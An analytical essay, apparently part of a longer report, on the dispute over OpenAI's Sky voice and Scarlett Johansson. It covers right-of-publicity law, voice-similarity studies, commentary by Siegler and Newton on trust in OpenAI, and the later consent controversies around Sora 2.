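Siegler thought the "her" post, and similar references to the film by other OpenAI employees, created a separate danger. Even if OpenAI had cast Sky innocently, it might have used "someone else's IP to tout" its own product. Part of Noonan's opinion supports him. Noonan relied on an earlier case in which a tobacco company had put the racing driver Lothar Motschenbacher's car in a television commercial. Viewers could not see his features and the company had changed the car's number, but some of them recognised the car and inferred that he was endorsing the cigarettes. The court held that the company had invaded his interest in his own identity, although it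 had hired nobody to imitate him. Johansson's lawyers could have argued that Altman's post similarly led people to associate Sky's voice with her.

OpenAI could have replied that Altman's post named a film, not an actress. The post is weak evidence of what OpenAI wanted when it cast the voice a year earlier. It is better evidence that Altman was happy for people to make the comparison in May 2024, when he already knew Johansson had declined to take part.

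### Discovery

Siegler wrote in his subtitle that the documents made OpenAI's case "for now". His reservation was about discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and messages. The Post had seen documents that OpenAI chose to share, but in a lawsuit Johansson's lawyers could have demanded the others. Siegler thought it would "potentially be game over" if someone at OpenAI had written, even in passing, that the voices needed to work as they do in *Her*.

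He was right about the risk but exaggerated the effect of that particular message. An engineer who wanted voices to *work* as they do in the film might mean only that they should reply quickly and cope with interruptions, and Altman had publicly praised the film's picture of human-computer interaction. A message asking for a voice that *sounded* like Johansson would be far worse. The Waits and Midler cases both had evidence of this kind. In the Waits case, the Ninth Circuit recounted that the agency's creative team "did a double take" at Carter's audition, and that its executive producer recalled trying to hire Waits for a Diet Coke commercial ("you never heard anybody say no so fast in your life"). In Midler's case, agency officials conceded at trial that they had told Hedwig to imitate her.

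Discovery also gave Johansson some leverage, whatever OpenAI's files contained. A company that could not be sure what hundreds of employees had written to one another had a reason to withdraw the voice and settle quietly, even if it believed it would win. OpenAI's decision to pause Sky is therefore weak evidence of wrongdoing.

### How similar the voices were

Johansson said her closest friends could not tell Sky's voice from hers. Sky's actress, in a statement her agent gave to The Washington Post, said the people who knew her well had never compared her to Johansson, and that the backlash at times "feels personal being that it's just my natural voice". Siegler took this to mean she was "clearly regretting" the job, but she also said she had been well informed about it and called it "an inevitable step toward the wave of the future". Jang, who had spent many hours listening to the actress,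 thought she sounded nothing like Johansson apart from a shared breathiness and huskiness.

NPR asked a speech laboratory at Arizona State University for a more objective comparison. The researchers, led by the computer scientist Visar Berisha, took Sky's voice from the GPT-4o demonstrations and used several AI models to measure its similarity to the voices of about 600 professional actresses. According to NPR's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024), Johansson's voice was closer to Sky's than 98% of the other actresses' voices were, but the models often rated Anne Hathaway's and Keri Russell's as closer still. The researchers also estimated the vocal tract length that would produce each voice, and got the same result for Sky and Johansson. Sky's voice was slightly higher and less breathy than Johansson's. It was more expressive than her voice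 in *Her*, and far more expressive than her ordinary speech. Berisha concluded that the voices were "similar but likely not identical". In June, IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match between Scarlett Johansson’s real voice* (2024) reported that another expert had compared the two and found no match.

The result supports the many listeners who heard a likeness, and makes it improbable that OpenAI built Sky from Johansson's recordings. It can't show whether OpenAI wanted the likeness. If Johansson's voice was closer to Sky's than those of 98% of the actresses, roughly a dozen of the 600 were at least as close as she was. A large casting call for warm, charismatic voices could easily have turned up someone who sounded like Johansson by accident, but it would also have been a good way to find a sound-alike on purpose. The measurements would be the same in either case, so only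 evidence of what people at OpenAI said and wanted could settle the question. NPR noted that it was still unknown whether Altman had ever privately told the casting team to take Johansson as an inspiration.

A jury would not have had to accept the laboratory's measurements. Humphrey thought a jury would probably have to decide whether Sky's voice was identifiable as Johansson's.

### The law in late 2026

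Johansson does not appear to have sued OpenAI, and in late 2026 a performer in her position would still depend largely on state law such as California's. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would let people sue under federal law over a realistic computer-generated voice that is "readily identifiable" as their own. However, a company like OpenAI would be liable only if it knew, or deliberately avoided knowing, that the voice was an unauthorised replica. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously in June, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the floor on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

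## What the episode meant for trust in OpenAI, from 24 May 2024

By 24 May Siegler had written three posts about Sky in a week and discussed it for another hour on John Gruber's podcast, *The Talk Show*. In *The Scarlett Letters* (2024), his newsletter that day, he explained that he loved *Her* but also thought the affair was "the perfect encapsulation of so many things going on right now". He listed creative workers' fears about AI, everyone else's fears about AI, a "litigious Avenger" (Johansson), and Sam Altman's "self-own with three letters". The list also included Altman's feud with his former co-founder Elon Musk, who owned the network where Altman had posted; investors backing one side or several; and Microsoft, which had committed heavily to OpenAI while also hedging.

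A self-own is an attempt to look clever that embarrasses only the person who makes it. Siegler had concluded the day before that the casting records favoured OpenAI, and the term fits that view because it is a criticism of how Altman publicised the voice, not of how OpenAI obtained it. It is also a fairly mild charge, of foolishness rather than dishonesty. Siegler never used the word "trust" in the four pieces he published on the dispute between 20 and 24 May. He came closest to the subject when he wrote about actors and other creative workers.

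### Creative workers

Siegler returned to creative workers in every post. On 21 May he pictured Hollywood and other creative workers rallying to Johansson "like the Avengers". The next day he wrote that, "legality aside", the optics played directly to the fears of many creatives. He thought OpenAI had written its post about the casting partly to reassure them, and paraphrased it as "we're not crushing the souls of talent here", adding, "Except for Scarlett Johansson." On 23 May he judged the documents good for OpenAI, but in the same post he tied the uproar to creative workers' fear that technology was about to crush them, and wrote, "Lawsuit or not, that's a major PR problem that OpenAI just uncorked."

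Siegler believed that the damage to OpenAI's reputation did not depend on the law, and he still believed this after seeing the evidence in OpenAI's favour. He did not say that creative workers were right to be afraid.

Siegler did not explain why evidence that cleared OpenAI of copying would fail to reassure actors, but the facts suggest a reason. A court would ask whether OpenAI had deliberately imitated Johansson. An actor deciding whether to work with OpenAI would also want to know how the company responds when someone says no, and the casting records reveal little about that. Even if nobody at the company tried to copy her, Altman asked Johansson again only days before the release, OpenAI went ahead without her answer, and its first account of the casting omitted both approaches.

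The innocent explanation, that OpenAI cast Sky without thinking of Johansson, might worry an actor even more, because it would mean an ordinary casting call produced a voice that many people took for hers. Her refusal had no consequences for OpenAI until she hired lawyers, and few voice actors could have made the company withdraw a product. On the other hand, five actors got well-paid work from that call. OpenAI had promised to pay them for as long as it used their voices, so the pause that satisfied Johansson may have cost Sky's actress money.

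Some of the distrust also rests on a mistake. In November 2025, a commentary in Fortune (2025) still referred to "an unlicensed replica of Scarlett Johansson's voice", eighteen months after The Washington Post had published strong evidence against that description. OpenAI could fairly complain about this, although it helped the less favourable story spread by keeping quiet about Altman's approaches to Johansson.

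### Casey Newton's claim of a pattern

Casey Newton made a much stronger claim in his technology newsletter, Platformer. On the day Johansson released her statement, he wrote that OpenAI "hasn't been the same company since Sam Altman returned as its CEO." The board had dismissed Altman in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid in his communications", and he came back within a week, after most of the staff had threatened to leave.

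Newton discussed the Johansson affair alongside other news from the same few days. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had helped to depose Altman, announced that he was leaving. Jan Leike, who helped lead the "superalignment" team under Sutskever, studying how to keep advanced AI safe, also resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team, less than a year after promising it 20 percent of the company's computing power. Vox reported that departing employees had to promise never to criticise OpenAI or give up their equity. Altman apologised and said the company would drop the threat to take back equity. Newton concluded that OpenAI was now telling "a story about winning at all costs", and asked why it would bother to get an actress's permission if it had no time for superalignment.

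Newton wrote before the casting records came out, and the part of his argument about Johansson now looks weak. He wrote that OpenAI responded to her refusal by going ahead with a voice "as similar to hers as it could get", but the company had recorded Sky before she refused. He also wrote that Altman negotiated with her "for the better part of a year", whereas Johansson described one offer, a refusal and one further request. The dates also don't fit the idea that OpenAI changed after Altman's return. OpenAI cast Sky, approached Johansson, heard her refusal and released the voice before the board dismissed him. Only the second approach, the demonstration and the "her" post came afterwards.

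Siegler's posts support some of this. Like Newton, he thought that Altman had wanted Johansson's voice, had drawn attention to the likeness himself and had alarmed creative workers. On 21 May he also shared Newton's suspicion that OpenAI had found a way round her refusal, but he moved away from it two days later. In his posts on the affair, he never mentions Sutskever, Leike, the exit agreements or the board's complaint about candour. He did not claim that OpenAI had changed since Altman's return or had stopped caring about safety. His list of 24 May is as broad as Newton's, but most of its items are disputes and worries about AI, not things OpenAI had done wrong.

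The pattern Newton described could hold even if OpenAI did not copy Johansson's voice. Leike's complaint and Altman's apology to former employees have nothing to do with her, and her case still raises a question about candour because OpenAI left details out of its first account of the casting. Newton thought the old board's charge against Altman was "worth revisiting". The following week, Fortune (2024) reported former director Helen Toner's account of that charge. She said Altman had for years withheld information from the board and in some cases lied to it outright, and that the directors had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched.

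Further evidence came out two years later, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) described the central fight as whether anyone could trust either Altman or Musk to put AI safety ahead of money and control. Fortune (2026) reported that Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Both witnesses had taken part in the attempt to remove Altman, though Sutskever later regretted his role and signed a letter supporting Altman's reinstatement, which he said he did to save the company. Their complaints concern the period before November 2023, so if they are right, the problem Newton identified was real but began earlier than he said.

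### Sora 2 and consent

OpenAI faced the question of consent again on 30 September 2025, when it released Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app. *OpenAI’s “Sora” Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (Barkin, 2025) describes how users could upload a "cameo" of themselves and have the software put them into any scene they described. They could also make videos with other people's characters, and one user put Ronald McDonald into an episode of *Love Is Blind*. OpenAI said it would reproduce people's voices and likenesses only if they opted in, but owners of copyrighted characters had to opt out to keep them out of videos.

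The studios had little time to do so. Newcomer's *Hollywood Sees OpenAI Turning its Back on the Movies* reports that OpenAI "tersely" told them and other rights holders of the policy only a week before the release, partly because it feared leaks. On 3 October, a few hours after Newcomer published remarks by OpenAI's head of media partnerships, Altman relented. In a blog post quoted by Futurism's *Opting In to Opt Out*, he promised rights holders more control over their characters, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness but with additional controls".

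Creative Artists Agency (CAA), which represents Johansson, withdrew its clients from Sora 2 the following week and said the app exposed them "to significant risk" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*). United Talent Agency, which called the app "exploitation, not innovation", and WME also withdrew their clients. Futurism reported that major agencies had accused OpenAI of "purposely misleading" them by telling some rights holders that they had to opt out and others the opposite.

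The agencies and OpenAI disagreed about whether actors, too, had been included by default. Two unnamed people told the Los Angeles Times that OpenAI had said before the launch that actors would appear in Sora 2 unless they opted out. Lee and Masunaga also report in *Hollywood-AI battle heats up, as OpenAI and studios clash over copyrights* that OpenAI replied that it had always intended to let actors and other public figures control the use of their likenesses.

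Whatever the policy was, it did not stop users from making videos of Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, without his permission during the invitation-only launch. In one, a synthetic Michael Jackson filmed himself with Cranston. Cranston alerted the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and on 20 October he, the union, OpenAI, CAA, United Talent Agency and the Association of Talent Agents issued a joint statement, which Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025) reprints. According to the statement, OpenAI had required opt-in for voice and likeness "from the start" and regretted "these unintentional generations". Vitrina's *Bryan Cranston, SAG-AFTRA and Agents Applaud Fixes to Open AI’s Sora 2* quotes Altman as adding that OpenAI was "deeply committed to protecting performers from the misappropriation of their voice and likeness".

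OpenAI probably had the policy it described. Altman had mentioned an opt-in model for likeness on 3 October, more than two weeks before the joint statement, and CAA and United Talent Agency put their names to OpenAI's account despite having harshly criticised the app. Parties who negotiate a joint statement do choose tactful wording, and the sources who remembered an opt-out for actors may have accurately repeated what someone at OpenAI told them. But even with a sound policy, OpenAI still let strangers use an actor's face and voice, because its filter failed to enforce that policy.

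The rule did not protect the dead either. Users put new words into Martin Luther King Jr.'s "I Have a Dream" speech, and OpenAI stopped them from depicting him only after his family complained. It then said that the families of public figures "should ultimately have control" over their relatives' likenesses, but families still had to ask for that control.

The Cranston videos were a clearer failure of consent than Sky, because Cranston was recognisable in them and had agreed to nothing, whereas Sky's actress had consented. Even so, OpenAI's stated rule for performers was what Johansson's supporters would have wanted. The two episodes are alike in how OpenAI treated people outside the company. It contacted Johansson's team two or three days before the demonstration and told the studios of its policy about a week before the release. Both times it went ahead, and it made concessions only after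 Johansson's lawyers wrote to it in the first case and Hollywood protested in the second. The Fortune commentary called this OpenAI's "ask forgiveness, not permission" approach and traced it from Johansson to Sora. That description fits the copyright policy and the launch of GPT-4o while Altman was still trying to reach Johansson, but it fits the casting of Sky poorly.

### Siegler's later posts

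Siegler was as taken with Sora 2 as he had been with GPT-4o. In *Sora Soars*, written in the app's first days, he said he found it nearly impossible to put down. One video he watched showed John F. Kennedy confessing that his favourite film was about the Care Bears. Siegler wrote that whether people should be allowed to make such videos was "above my pay grade". He expected others to write about the troubling aspects, "and rightfully so", though he did predict that Hollywood "will not be pleased".

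In *Sora's Slop Hits Different* (5 October 2025), he called intellectual property the elephant in the room and admitted that he had no idea how the matter would or should end. His first thought was that Hollywood should "play nicely" with Sora, but he saw that this would be hard for an industry already worried about AI. "To many, this will seem like validation of that concern," he wrote. He had written something very similar about Sky, and both times he reported the fear without saying whether he shared it. He was more definite about the inconvenience to users, who would think of a video and wait for it before a copyright restriction blocked it. He wanted OpenAI to either warn them immediately or buy the rights.

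Siegler had already written about how technology companies and artists should settle their differences. In March 2025 more than 400 film-makers, actors and musicians, including Bette Midler, signed a letter asking the White House to preserve copyright protections against AI companies. In *Hollywood vs. AI*, Siegler agreed that there were "real issues", but he thought the famous names made the letter look like a publicity stunt and that Hollywood mainly wanted to get paid. Later that month ChatGPT users filled social media with pictures in the style of the Japanese animation studio Studio Ghibli. In *A Spirited Debate Around AI*, he advised artists to work out how to earn money from the technology, because trying to stop it was "folly".

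Siegler's proposal to pay people would help an illustrator whose work was used to train a model without payment, but it does not address people who do not want to sell. It would not have helped Johansson, who had, for personal reasons, turned down Altman's offer to hire her. She objected because she believed OpenAI had not respected her refusal.

Siegler criticised OpenAI's conduct most sharply over its treatment of Disney. In December 2025 Disney agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and license more than 200 characters to it for three years. The deal excluded actors' likenesses, according to *The Mouse and the Model* (2025). About three months later OpenAI shut Sora down, apparently to Disney's surprise, and the investment collapsed. In *So Long, Sora*, Siegler wrote that OpenAI "seemingly did them dirty", and that the episode was "pretty wild" even by the company's standards. Michael Traube,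 a lawyer at Hughes Hubbard (2026), suggested less damningly that the two companies might never have agreed final terms. Siegler conceded in his post that Sora had been an "IP minefield" and had raised real ethical questions about reviving the dead, but he was sorry to lose it.

None of these three posts about Sora mentions Johansson. Siegler also remained an enthusiastic user of ChatGPT's voice feature, which had started the dispute. In *The First True AI Chatbot* (July 2026), he described a 20-minute spoken conversation with ChatGPT about black holes, and he most liked how natural it felt.
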